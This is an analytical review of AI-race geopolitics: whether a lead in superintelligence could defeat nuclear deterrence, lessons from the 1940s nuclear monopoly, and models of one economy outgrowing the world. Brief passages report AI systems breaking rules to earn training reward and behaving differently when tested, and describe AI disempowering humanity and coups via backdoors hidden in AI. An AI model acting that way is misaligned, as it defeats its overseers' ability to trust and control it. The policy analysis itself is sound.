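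By this argument, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, at least ten times the normal pace. At that pace, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of normal weapons research. Western experts put American models six months ahead of Chinese ones. That lead would equal five years of research, or less if Chinese AI also sped up Chinese weapons research. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could still be enough if AI went from human level to far beyond it in that time.

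Nobody has measured a tenfold speed-up in weapons research. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) use the same factor as an illustration in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI. If AI made undersea sensing progress ten times faster from 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress by 2040, when the US Navy would still be waiting for the last of the submarines it is planning now. But they also report that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have suggested that AI could slow science by letting researchers make good predictions from wrong theories.

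A country also has to produce new weapons and learn to use them. James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, production lines, training and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with one another. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that a feast is no use to someone whose jaw is wired shut. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build the factories too. In that case, the country would need an industrial boom before it gained its weapons lead, and its rival's AI would keep improving in the meantime.

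The Gulf War is also a poor guide to what happens after a victory. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition stopped once it had freed Kuwait, so Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. Iraq obstructed the United Nations inspectors sent to dismantle its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. The United States had helped to beat the Iraqi army in about four days, but twelve years later it still could not tell whether Iraq was complying, and in 2003 it invaded over weapons that turned out not to exist.

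*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, distinguishes two kinds of military dominance. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overwhelm its rivals with cyberweapons, drones or electromagnetic pulses, but their nuclear deterrent would still work. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also neutralize that deterrent. The Gulf War is a precedent only for subnuclear dominance.

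Subnuclear dominance could still decide wars over places that neither side would risk a nuclear war for. Fearon gives the example of Azerbaijan, which conquered Nagorno-Karabakh partly because it was early to exploit drones. Such dominance would probably not end the AI race, because nobody could safely invade a nuclear-armed rival to stop its AI programme.

### Disarming a nuclear rival

Fearon's chapter *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* argues that AI is unlikely to end nuclear deterrence. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. If enough of a state's weapons would survive a surprise attack, it has a secure second strike, and any invader, however strong, risks losing its own cities.

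Fearon uses North Korea as an example. South Korea has more than twice as many people, the United States about 14 times as many and China about 50 times as many, and North Korea's economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a country would have needed a great power to protect it from a determined attacker. Now its own arsenal deters an invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, but it has not been able to make the Kim government give up its nuclear programme. Economic growth from AI would not change this, because a larger American economy would not remove the threat to American cities.

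Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. An American demand that China close its AI programme would start such a crisis, and if the loser of the AI race loses everything, as the dominance doctrine claims, China would accept a very high risk of nuclear war.

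Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours that there are three ways to defeat a second strike. The attacker can destroy the rival's whole arsenal in one blow, cut the communications that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down whatever it launches.

#### Destroying the arsenal

Submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, the oceans are noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. In the breakthrough Winter-Levy finds most plausible, underwater drones patrol continuously and AI combines data from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar, which may pick up the faint wakes that submarines leave on the surface. There is some precedent for this in the US Navy's record from the 1960s to the 1980s, when it was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines,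 which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean.

The attacker has to find every submarine at the same moment, because a single one can carry up to 200 warheads. The defender can respond by jamming the attacker's sensors, playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers or guarding the waters where its submarines patrol. AI would need sensors that worked in every ocean and that decoys could not fool.

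Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, doubts that any computer could do this. Fearon reports that Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) uses theoretical computer science to argue that combining so much sensor data is intractable, perhaps even for a quantum computer. Such results usually concern exact solutions to the hardest cases. An attacker might manage with good approximations, although a nuclear first strike leaves little room for error. Geist also thinks AI may help with deception more than detection. It would then protect deterrence by acting as a "fog of war machine," a phrase quoted in Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

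Another of Fearon's objections is that nobody can test a first strike. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work together on the first attempt. If an attacker had to destroy 300 weapons and had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying them all would be about 5 percent. At 99.9 percent per weapon, the chance would be 74 percent, and at 99.99 percent it would be 97 percent. These figures are invented, and a real attacker would not know its own. A flaw shared by every weapon, such as a sensor that mistakes decoys for launchers, might not be discovered until the attack. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know for certain where all of China's nuclear weapons were. AI would overcome this objection only if a leader trusted its untested forecasts enough to risk losing cities.

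How much certainty a leader needs depends on the prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the gamble, in which a first strike pays if

V > (I + (1 − p) × D) / p

V is the value of disarming the rival, I is the cost of the attack, D is the damage from retaliation and p is the chance that the strike succeeds. If D is 100 and I is 1, a strike with an even chance of success is worthwhile only if V is more than 102. With a 95 percent chance, V only has to be more than about 6. Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani, concludes that even a 95 percent effective strike would leave the geopolitical stakes unchanged. That is right if "95 percent effective" means destroying 95 percent of the warheads, since the rest could still destroy cities. If it means a 95 percent chance of destroying all of them, a leader who thought success would bring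 control of the whole future might strike.

The paper contrasts this with a race to AGI, where it assumes the loser cannot retaliate. Waiting then brings no safety, so everyone rushes. If Fearon is right, the loser can retaliate and the incentive to rush is weaker.

Fearon also sees limits on what AI could predict. If a general chooses between plans of attack by tossing a coin in private, no intelligence can know the choice in advance. A missile crew could pick its next hiding place the same way. AI could get around a random choice only by observing its result, which for missiles would mean watching every launcher continuously. Larger events, such as whether a war between the United States and China would turn nuclear, depend on more hidden interactions than anyone could observe, and simulations of them rest on assumptions that no real war has tested.

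#### Cutting communications and stopping missiles

AI might find it easier to hack the networks that carry launch orders than to find submarines. Fearon proposes separating these networks much more strictly from the outside world and using strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. A communications blackout would also probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or topple the government before it ended. AI would probably have to blackmail or brainwash officers to defeat these precautions. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could do that, but suspects that nuclear weapons might not be among the top five problems in such a world.

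On missile defence, Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel with about 300 missiles, 99 percent of which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted. That rate is very good against conventional weapons, but if all 300 missiles had carried nuclear warheads, three would have got through.

A perfect missile defence might just lead a rival to deliver its weapons another way. Fearon suggests that the rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or release underwater drones near ports. Russia, partly out of concern about American missile defences, has worked on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. AI would have to find every such device crossing a border or approaching a coast, as well as any already in place.

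#### The argument from cost

The best reply to Fearon is that AI could make a disarming strike affordable. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, grants that such a strike is out of reach today. The attacker would have to stop the rival from launching on warning (firing as soon as its sensors report an attack), destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept any surviving missiles, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. These tasks are physically possible but too expensive. For example, if a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, missile defence is uneconomical. AI could change that by cutting the interceptor's cost to, say, $100,000.

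Most of the cost of aerospace products is intellectual work. At Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two American launch companies, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration for another 21 to 22 percent. Pimpale argues that with AI doing this work, the leading country could afford satellites that search the oceans for submarines, tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, and missiles so accurate that very small warheads would be enough. A disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people rather than the tens of millions Cold War planners expected. The lower death toll would weaken one of the main restraints on past leaders, including Eisenhower.

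The company accounts support a smaller saving than the hundredfold one in the example, which cuts the cost of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000. If research and administration became free, the remaining costs would be 31 to 51 percent of the total, making products two to three times cheaper. Pimpale replies that research and administration also make bought-in parts expensive, so savings could build up along the supply chain. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand dollars. But the forecast is for costs to fall tenfold by the mid-2030s, which in the example would only make the interceptor cost the same as the missile.

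The argument also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. A rival six months behind would soon have similar savings and could spend them on decoys and extra launchers. The leader would need to keep a large lead for the years it takes to build the satellites and interceptors, and the rival could watch the buildup.

Fearon and Pimpale therefore disagree mostly about time. Fearon expects the defender to notice the threat and adapt, while Pimpale describes a leader that builds too cheaply for the defender to keep up. Lalwani agrees that a fast takeoff could change the calculation. With a lead like today's, Fearon has the better argument, because nuclear powers already have, or could soon build, everything the countermeasures require. A secret lead of several years would be much more dangerous.

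Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that Fearon sets superintelligence aside too quickly on the grounds that people cannot define it. A threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine. Asking whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas asking how humans could defeat them.

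Fearon answers that if superintelligence could do anything physics allows, no policy could guard against it. He adds that racing for it would not make much sense either, since no country could safely trust even its own leaders with such power. LawAI, a legal research institute, similarly argues that the winner of the race will not rule the world if AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, and that if AI is going to break deterrence, nuclear powers will take great risks to preserve it, whoever is ahead.

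### The American nuclear monopoly

A country that could disarm all the others would still have to decide to do it. The closest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The United States considered both a settlement and force. In 1946 it presented a settlement, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations. An international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work, with inspections and punishments that no country could veto. The United States would have given up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union, which was already developing a bomb, wanted the Americans to disarm first and rejected the plan. Von Neumann and some senior officers favoured a preventive attack.

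The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had about a dozen bombs in 1947 and about fifty in 1948, and its bombers would have had to fly from overseas bases. It did not know where all the Soviet nuclear sites were, and the Soviet army could have answered an attack by overrunning western Europe. The danger of a Soviet bomb also seemed distant, because in 1948 American intelligence thought the most likely date for one was mid-1953. The monopoly did not even deter the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

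Aschenbrenner cites a later part of nuclear history as a model for the AI deal, when the United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they agreed not to build weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty formalised this bargain in 1968. By then five countries had tested nuclear weapons, and the treaty let them keep their arsenals. It restrained latecomers but did nothing to disarm the main rival, which an AI settlement would have to do.

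An AI monopoly might be easier to use than the American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s. Stopping the Soviet nuclear programme by force would have meant mass killing, but AI might disable a rival's data centre or command network with few deaths. An AI lead might also widen because AI can help design better AI, whereas having a bomb did not help the United States design the next one. AI is also easier to keep secret than the atomic bomb was after Hiroshima.

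In other ways it would be harder. President Truman faced a rival without nuclear weapons, while an American president today would face China's arsenal. Making a nuclear bomb also requires scarce uranium or plutonium and large plants to produce them, while AI software can cross a border on a hard drive.

### How a bid for dominance can fail

A country that tries for dominance may provoke a war or lose control of its own AI before it succeeds. It may also lose the race. Rendall and colleagues point out that a race has at most one winner, which need not be the United States.

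#### Preventive war

The closer a leader comes to disarming its rivals, the more reason they have to attack first. In Pruet and colleagues' comparison, a lagging state can tolerate being behind if AI's benefits arrive gradually, and would only lose by attacking. If the benefits arrive in a sudden, decisive jump, waiting may look worse than war. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes turning the danger of preemptive attack into a standing threat of sabotage.

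Rendall and colleagues give reasons why such a war might not happen. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a strike on data centres could lead to nuclear war. It is also unclear whether cyberattacks would stop a rival's programme, and many leaders will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late. But the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a visible takeoff in a rival's laboratories might look at least as threatening. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China and the United States might fight over anyway.

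Karl Mueller, who also wrote a chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that what leaders believe about AI matters more than what it can do. Fear of a disarming strike could start a war even if such a strike were technically impossible. Mueller also notes that China might not want to attack. It could instead let the Americans make the advances first, then copy the results and try to use them better.

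A leading country could try to avoid war by hiding its progress. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes a state that gets close to a decisive advantage, is found out, and offers token concessions while secretly continuing. The post cites the Soviet biological weapons programme as a precedent for delaying outside scrutiny, since two years passed between a defector's disclosures and foreign inspections. With AI, a delay of a few months might be enough to gain the advantage. The author thinks this story most closely matches the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues.

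#### Loss of control

The scenario's other ending, the race ending, most resembles a story in which a state rushes towards superintelligence and neglects safety. The AI then kills or disempowers everyone, and the race between countries ends without a winner. Amadori and colleagues note that people who expect this largely agree with the dominance doctrine about how fast AI will progress and how powerful it will be, but disagree with it about whether the AI's operators can keep control.

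Rendall and colleagues argue that racing makes this more likely because it leaves less time for alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals its makers intend) and makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on safety. AI systems already sometimes knowingly break rules to earn a reward in training, and some behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers thought power-seeking AI had at least an even chance of emerging by 2043.

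Aschenbrenner argues that the danger is a reason to seek a bigger lead, because a country two years ahead could spend six months of its lead on safety, while a country two months ahead could not. This helps only if the leader is willing to give up some of its lead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. A large lead would also give rivals more reason to attack.

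#### One author's odds

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* offers a guess of 58% for the chance of catastrophe, and failed bids for dominance account for 50 of those percentage points.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If a bid for dominance had a 50 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe instead of 25 percent, the chance of a single dominant power would rise from 17 to 33 percent and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 42 percent. The calculation also assumes that every bid for dominance either succeeds or ends in catastrophe. It leaves out the case Fearon thinks most likely, in which a leader with far better AI still cannot disarm its nuclear rivals.

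### Staying ahead afterwards

A winner would have to keep its rivals from starting again. At first it could watch large data centres and chip factories, which are hard to hide. But Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. The winner would then have to monitor ordinary computers, both in other countries and at home. It would also have to protect its own models, because a rival that stole a copy would regain much of what it had lost.

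A negotiated settlement would need the same monitoring. Aschenbrenner's deal also depends on an American promise not to interfere in China's affairs. Once China could no longer defend itself, it could not enforce that promise, and a later president might not keep it. If China expected this, it would have a strong reason to resist while it still could.

The winner's own government could also fall. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls the superintelligence takes over the state. An engineer or a hacker could prepare one by hiding a backdoor in the system. Coups normally need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse, but an army of AI systems loyal to one person would obey. Aschenbrenner describes this danger in a dictatorship, where robot police and near-perfect lie detection could keep a ruler in power permanently, but an American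 leader would have the same tools.

Secrecy would add to the danger. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* suggests that automation could let a very small number of people pursue dominance without the rest of their project knowing. The people best placed to object might not find out until the attempt was over.

A winner could instead give its advantage away. In another of the post's stories, the leading country uses its superintelligence to give all people a roughly equal say in the future. The nearest historical parallel is the Baruch Plan, in which the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs, but only after the Soviet Union had accepted inspections.

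## One country outgrows the rest of the world

A country that cannot disarm its rivals might still outgrow them. If its economy grew much faster than theirs for long enough, it would produce almost all of the world's output, and its rivals would have too little money, compute and industry to compete. Tom Davidson makes this argument in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. He tentatively concludes that a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

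*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers, considers a milder version of the idea. It asks whether AI will bring a second Great Divergence. The first came with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled far ahead of the rest.

### How a larger economy could pull away

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, by a similar percentage each year whatever their size. If one country's economy is twice as large as another's and both grow at 3 percent a year, the first stays twice as large.

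Davidson expects AGI to change this. Growth today depends on the number of workers, and no country can manufacture people. A country with AGI and capable robots could use part of its output to make more workers, who would increase output and allow it to make still more. Its growth rate would rise as its economy expanded, which economists call superexponential growth.

A simple formula for it is

dY/dt = 0.1Y²

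where Y is the size of the economy and t is time in years. The growth rate is 0.1 times Y, so an economy of size 1 starts out growing at 10 percent a year and an economy of size 0.5 at 5 percent. An economy that starts at size S has reached S / (1 − 0.1 × S × t) after t years.

| Year | Leader | Follower | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.67 | 75% |
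| 8 | 5 | 0.83 | 86% |
| 9 | 10 | 0.91 | 92% |

The follower's growth also speeds up every year, but it stays ten years behind the leader on the same path. It reaches size 1, where the leader started, in year 10. The gap in size grows faster and faster because the leader grows more in each decade than in the one before. Davidson gives a similar example. At 3 percent growth, an economy that is 50 percent larger than another is about 14 years ahead. If growth sped up until output doubled every two years, a 14-year lead would equal seven doublings, making the leader 128 times as large.

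The formula reaches infinity in year 10, so a real economy could follow it only until it ran into physical limits. Most economists, as Davidson acknowledges, do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. Estimates collected by the Council of Economic Advisers range from a gain of about 1 percent in output over ten years to a gain of 45 percent. Even the largest gain would not let the United States outgrow the rest of the world. If American output rose by 45 percent and no other country's output grew, the American share of the world economy would go from about 25 percent to 33 percent and stay there.

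Those estimates assume that AI replaces only some human work, and the Council leaves AGI out of its analysis. It cites a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which machines can do every human job and the economy grows by 45 percent a year. If one country grew at that rate while the others grew at 3 percent, its economy would grow about thirtyfold relative to theirs within a decade. So the argument depends on AI that can do nearly all work, including physical work.

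### Trade, supply chains and copying

Countries that trade with one another grow together, so Davidson compares trading blocs instead of single countries. If the whole world got AGI at once and the United States tried to grow without trading partners, the other 75 percent of the world economy could form a bloc and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with partners.

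Davidson thinks AI could lift the United States past that mark. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar gain relative to everyone else would take the United States to about 72 percent, or China to two thirds. The comparison is weak because Britain's rise took four centuries and ended at 8 percent, and a tiny economy can multiply its share much more easily than one that already produces a quarter of world output.

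A bloc looks slightly more feasible. Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 percent, so almost every member would have to stay in. They would also have to trust each other, since if 51 people out of 100 can shut out the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later shut out the remaining 25. Davidson answers that a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and that a single country would not have this problem because its government could stop regions from breaking away.

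No country or bloc makes everything it needs, either. Advanced chips depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and on many other specialised suppliers. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third, which would leave a leader with more than half of world output still ahead. The leader might accept a few bad months, or loosen its trade ties gradually. But the losses need not be equal. If a leader with 60 percent of world output lost two thirds of it, while the others found substitutes and lost only half of theirs, the two sides would have equal output. Suppliers like ASML could also refuse a bad deal from the leader and wait for a better offer from the second-placed country.

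#### Copying

Davidson finds copying the hardest objection to answer. A country behind the frontier can adopt inventions without paying to discover them, which helped Japan and later China grow faster than the United States in the twentieth century. Followers already copy AI models quickly, and physical products would be even harder to protect, because anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

Ordinary commerce would spread the technology even if nobody stole it. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American companies would earn the most from their AI by selling it abroad. In Davidson's example, an American superintelligence shows workers in Germany how to use their existing factory to build robots, which then build more robots there. If several American companies offer the same service, the Germans may keep most of the profit. To prevent this, the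 US government would have to forbid the sales, which would make Americans poorer for a time and send the customers to Chinese AI companies.

Davidson concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only if it made a deliberate, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A bloc of the United States and its allies might keep its technology from authoritarian countries by extending today's export controls on AI chips. A small group that had taken over the American government in a coup might keep it from everyone else.

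Copying might be too slow to matter, though. If the leader's technology advanced a hundred times faster than today and foreign engineers still took a year to work out how a product was made, every copy would be obsolete before it reached the market. The engineers would have AI to help them, and if it were as good as the leader's, copying should speed up as much as inventing. Followers' chances would therefore depend on how much worse their AI was. A six-month lag is tolerable at today's pace, but at a hundred times that pace it would equal fifty years of today's progress. Followers would have a better chance if AI software began improving more slowly while the industrial boom still had years to run, because they could then build factories with AI nearly as good as the leader's.

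#### Factories and rivals

For one economy to outgrow the rest of the world, its robots and factories would have to double many times, so the outcome may depend on how fast they double. Davidson considers an extreme case in which only one company has frontier AI for nine months, and it starts with $1 trillion of machines and buildings. To overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion, the company would have to double its stock every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson estimates one doubling a year just after AGI, which would bring the company to $1.7 trillion. Davidson later judged the company's chances to be higher, because its AI might improve a great deal before the nine months began, but still thinks it is unlikely to succeed.

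A country starts from a much better position. With a quarter of the world's capital, the United States would need only about 1.6 more doublings than everyone else to reach half. It could in principle do this even if each doubling took a year, as long as the others grew more slowly.

Other countries could also intervene, a possibility that Davidson's essay deliberately leaves out. They would notice an economy that doubles every year. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that they could threaten war, or refuse to supply parts for making chips, until the leading country gave them access to its models. Such threats would work less well against a coalition that included the whole chip supply chain.

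### Resources in space

Even a very large economic lead might be temporary. The leader's growth would stop accelerating once it had discovered most of the useful technology that physics allows, and its rivals could then catch up by adopting that technology. Davidson's second argument is that a leader could prevent this by taking resources that nobody owns yet.

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that collected the rest could in theory increase its output about a billionfold, if it did not run short of materials. If the United States had 90 percent of world output when this became possible and took 90 percent of the solar system's resources, its rivals together would still have only a ninth of its energy and materials even if they later matched its technology.

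This would make an existing lead permanent, but it would create one only if the race for space rewarded whoever got there first, so that a country with 60 percent of world output could take more than 90 percent of the resources. Davidson leaves open whether it would. Other countries would have strong reason to resist, because they would know that the loss would be permanent. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also forbids countries to claim territory in space, although governments disagree about whether it bans taking resources there, so it is doubtful that a country could complete this route without breaking international norms.

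### RAND's model of a lasting lead

Davidson asks whether size can lead to further growth. Sytsma (2026), in the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, asks whether an early lead in AGI can likewise keep growing. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which feedback keeps widening the gap until nothing the follower could feasibly do would restore the balance in time. Under this definition, the lead can start small, but it has to keep growing.

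The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and assumes that AGI can replace human workers completely. The leader begins with better AI, wider use of it and more hardware, and this initial advantage fades after 3 to 24 months. What happens next depends on how the gaps affect each other. With simpler letters than Sytsma's, and with plenty of hardware, the two main equations are:

dx/dt = bz − mx

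dz/dt = rx − nz

- x is the gap in the quality of the two blocs' AI, and z is the gap in how widely they use it. Both are measured on a logarithmic scale.
- b is how much wider use improves the leader's AI, through data and experience.
- r is how much better AI leads to wider use.
- m and n are the rates at which the two gaps would close by themselves, as the follower copies the leader and the leader's own market fills up.

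The lead lasts in any of three cases. The first is an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up AI research by more than copying helps the follower, so m is negative. m is the same kind of quantity as k − a in the simple equation for the gap between two developers.

The second is a flywheel between use and quality, which doesn't require self-improving AI. The gaps keep growing if b × r is larger than m × n. In one of Sytsma's examples, b is 0.2, r is 0.4, and m and n are both 0.15. That makes b × r 0.08 and m × n 0.0225, so both gaps would grow even though each would shrink on its own.

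The third involves hardware. When the leader runs short of chips, data centres or electricity, it cannot use its AI as widely as it would like, and the flywheel stalls. But the leader can invest its extra income in more hardware. Let i be the strength of this reinvestment, and j the rate at which the hardware gap closes by itself. The lead lasts if

b × i > m × (j − i)

In the same example, j is 0.15 and i is 0.05. The left side is 0.010 and the right side is 0.015, so the shortage of hardware lets the follower catch up. If i rises to 0.07, the sides become 0.014 and 0.012, and the gap between the leader and the follower grows. On Sytsma's scale, this is roughly the difference between putting 5 percent and 7 percent of national output into AI infrastructure each year. The shortage now favors the leader, because only the richer bloc can afford to build enough hardware to overcome it. If other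 kinds of investment adjust slowly, the divergence takes longer but usually still happens.

#### What the simulations show

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The gap closed in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income per person reached at least 100 times the follower's within twenty years. In the rest, the gap was still widening, but so slowly that the leader ended up only about 30 percent richer on average. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the follower caught up.

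If the leader's income per person were a hundred times the follower's and their populations were equal, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would spend as much in one year as the follower earns in ten. To open that gap in twenty years, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025) estimates that by 2045, economies in which AI agents make up at least 90 percent of the research workforce would be growing at least 25 points faster than economies that use AI only as a tool.

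The simulation results depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew m from the range −0.5 to 0.3, which meant about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs assumed an intelligence explosion. Of those, 1,942 reached the hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, only 82 did, 80 through hardware and 2 through the flywheel. In this model, a lead without self-improving AI becomes overwhelming in about one run in eighteen. For anyone who thinks that copying will keep up with feedback, the report is evidence that extreme dominance is unlikely.

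#### What followers can do

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower responds once the leader is five times richer. One response, full-stack denial, slows the leader's research and restricts its access to hardware. Another, ecosystem containment, keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each response prevented a hundredfold gap that would otherwise have occurred.

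| Response | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial | medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial | strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment | strong | 1% | 19% |

Once an intelligence explosion has begun, almost nothing helps the follower. Even strong denial delays the hundredfold gap by little more than a year. Without an intelligence explosion, the follower has a good chance, although the figures in the last column come from only about 80 runs.

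Sytsma therefore advises governments to watch which feedback is at work, above all how fast each bloc is adopting AI and how much it is investing in hardware. They should also prepare separate plans for the different cases and be ready to act before they are certain. In a shorter article, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the median time to a hundredfold gap as about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one, though the fastest case took only three years. Sytsma also warns there that export controls on advanced chips may not be enough, because China could gain a lasting advantage by using AI more widely and building more infrastructure, even with weaker models.

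Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This is most true in an intelligence explosion, where strong denial prevents about a quarter of the extreme gaps if it starts early and far fewer if it starts late. Without an explosion, force matters a great deal, since strong denial that starts late works three times as often as weak denial that starts at the same time.

The model leaves out trade between the blocs, other countries, alliances and the possibility that people lose control of AI. It also assumes that the rate of copying stays the same however large the gap becomes. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster from further behind, some of the runaway leads would settle at a very large but finite gap. The difference may matter little to a follower that is 50 times poorer, but it affects whether the race has ended, because a leader whose gap has stopped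 growing has to keep working to hold it.

### Britain and American semiconductors

Sytsma's article begins with two leads that did not last, Britain's in industry and America's in semiconductors. Britain's share of world manufacturing rose from 1.9 percent in 1750 to 22.9 percent in 1880, according to Macmillan's textbook table *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide*. By 1900 it had fallen to 18.5 percent, and the United States had 23.6 percent. Britain's lead in manufacturing per person lasted longer. In 1860 Britain manufactured three times as much per person as the United States and more than four times as much as Germany. By 1913 the United States was ahead, with 126 to Britain's 115 on an index in Macmillan that sets Britain in 1900 at 100.

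Britain tried to keep its technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had worked in an English cotton mill, left anyway in 1789 and had spinning machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. Know-how also seems to have spread to other countries well before they matched Britain's scale. *Comparative Productivity in British and German Manufacturing Before World War II*, by Broadberry and Burhop, found that workers in the two countries' factories were about equally productive from 1871 to 1938. But in 1880 Germany manufactured less than a third as much per person as Britain, because it had not yet built enough factories.

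Neither of Sytsma's main feedback loops worked strongly for Britain. A spinning machine did not help anyone invent a better one, and British investors put much of their money abroad, including into American railways, instead of using it to extend Britain's industrial lead.

The lead did last against countries that could not copy it. China's share of world manufacturing fell from 33 percent in 1800 to 6 percent in 1900, and South Asia's fell from 20 percent to under 2 percent. China took most of the following century to begin catching up. A follower in the AI race could resemble Germany or nineteenth-century China, depending on whether it has the scientists, industry and government to use what it copies. China now has all three, but it is short of chips.

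America's lead in semiconductors was shorter. Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947, and its parent company began licensing it in 1952. The company that became Sony was an early licensee. By the mid-1980s Japanese firms were selling more chips than American ones. American firms regained the lead in sales in the 1990s, but much of the manufacturing moved to Taiwan and South Korea. Sytsma counts this as dominance lost, which is true of manufacturing but less true of design. Chinese companies still train almost all their AI models on American hardware, according to the Council of Economic Advisers.

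Better chips helped engineers design the next chips, so semiconductors had some of the feedback that cotton machines lacked, but it was too weak to offset licensing, imitation and foreign investment over four decades. AI would differ if it did most of the work of inventing its successors and the leader could keep those successors, and the products they design, from its rivals. Evidence from Anthropic suggests that the first condition is partly met, but the roughly constant lag of open-weight models suggests that the second is not.

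### Rivals that keep their nuclear weapons

Economic size alone would not end the race while rivals kept their nuclear weapons. A growing lead makes it hard for rivals to catch up for as long as growth accelerates. In the example with the formula, the follower never closes its ten-year lag. But it nearly doubles in size during the nine years when its share collapses, so it can afford more compute every year, and in time it will have everything the leader has now. Once the leader's growth levels off, the follower can catch up unless the leader has taken control of the resources in space.

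Economic size does much less to stop rivals from trying to catch up. Sytsma leaves open whether a decisive economic advantage would bring military or political dominance. A nuclear power with 1 percent of world output could still deter an attack on its laboratories, much as North Korea deters an invasion today.

The leader could use its wealth to stop a rival. It could buy the sensors and interceptors needed to disarm one. This is the military route again, though it would take longer to prepare, and rivals would still be tempted to attack while they could. The leader could also move so much of its industry into space that nuclear retaliation would do it less damage, though most of its people would presumably still live on Earth.

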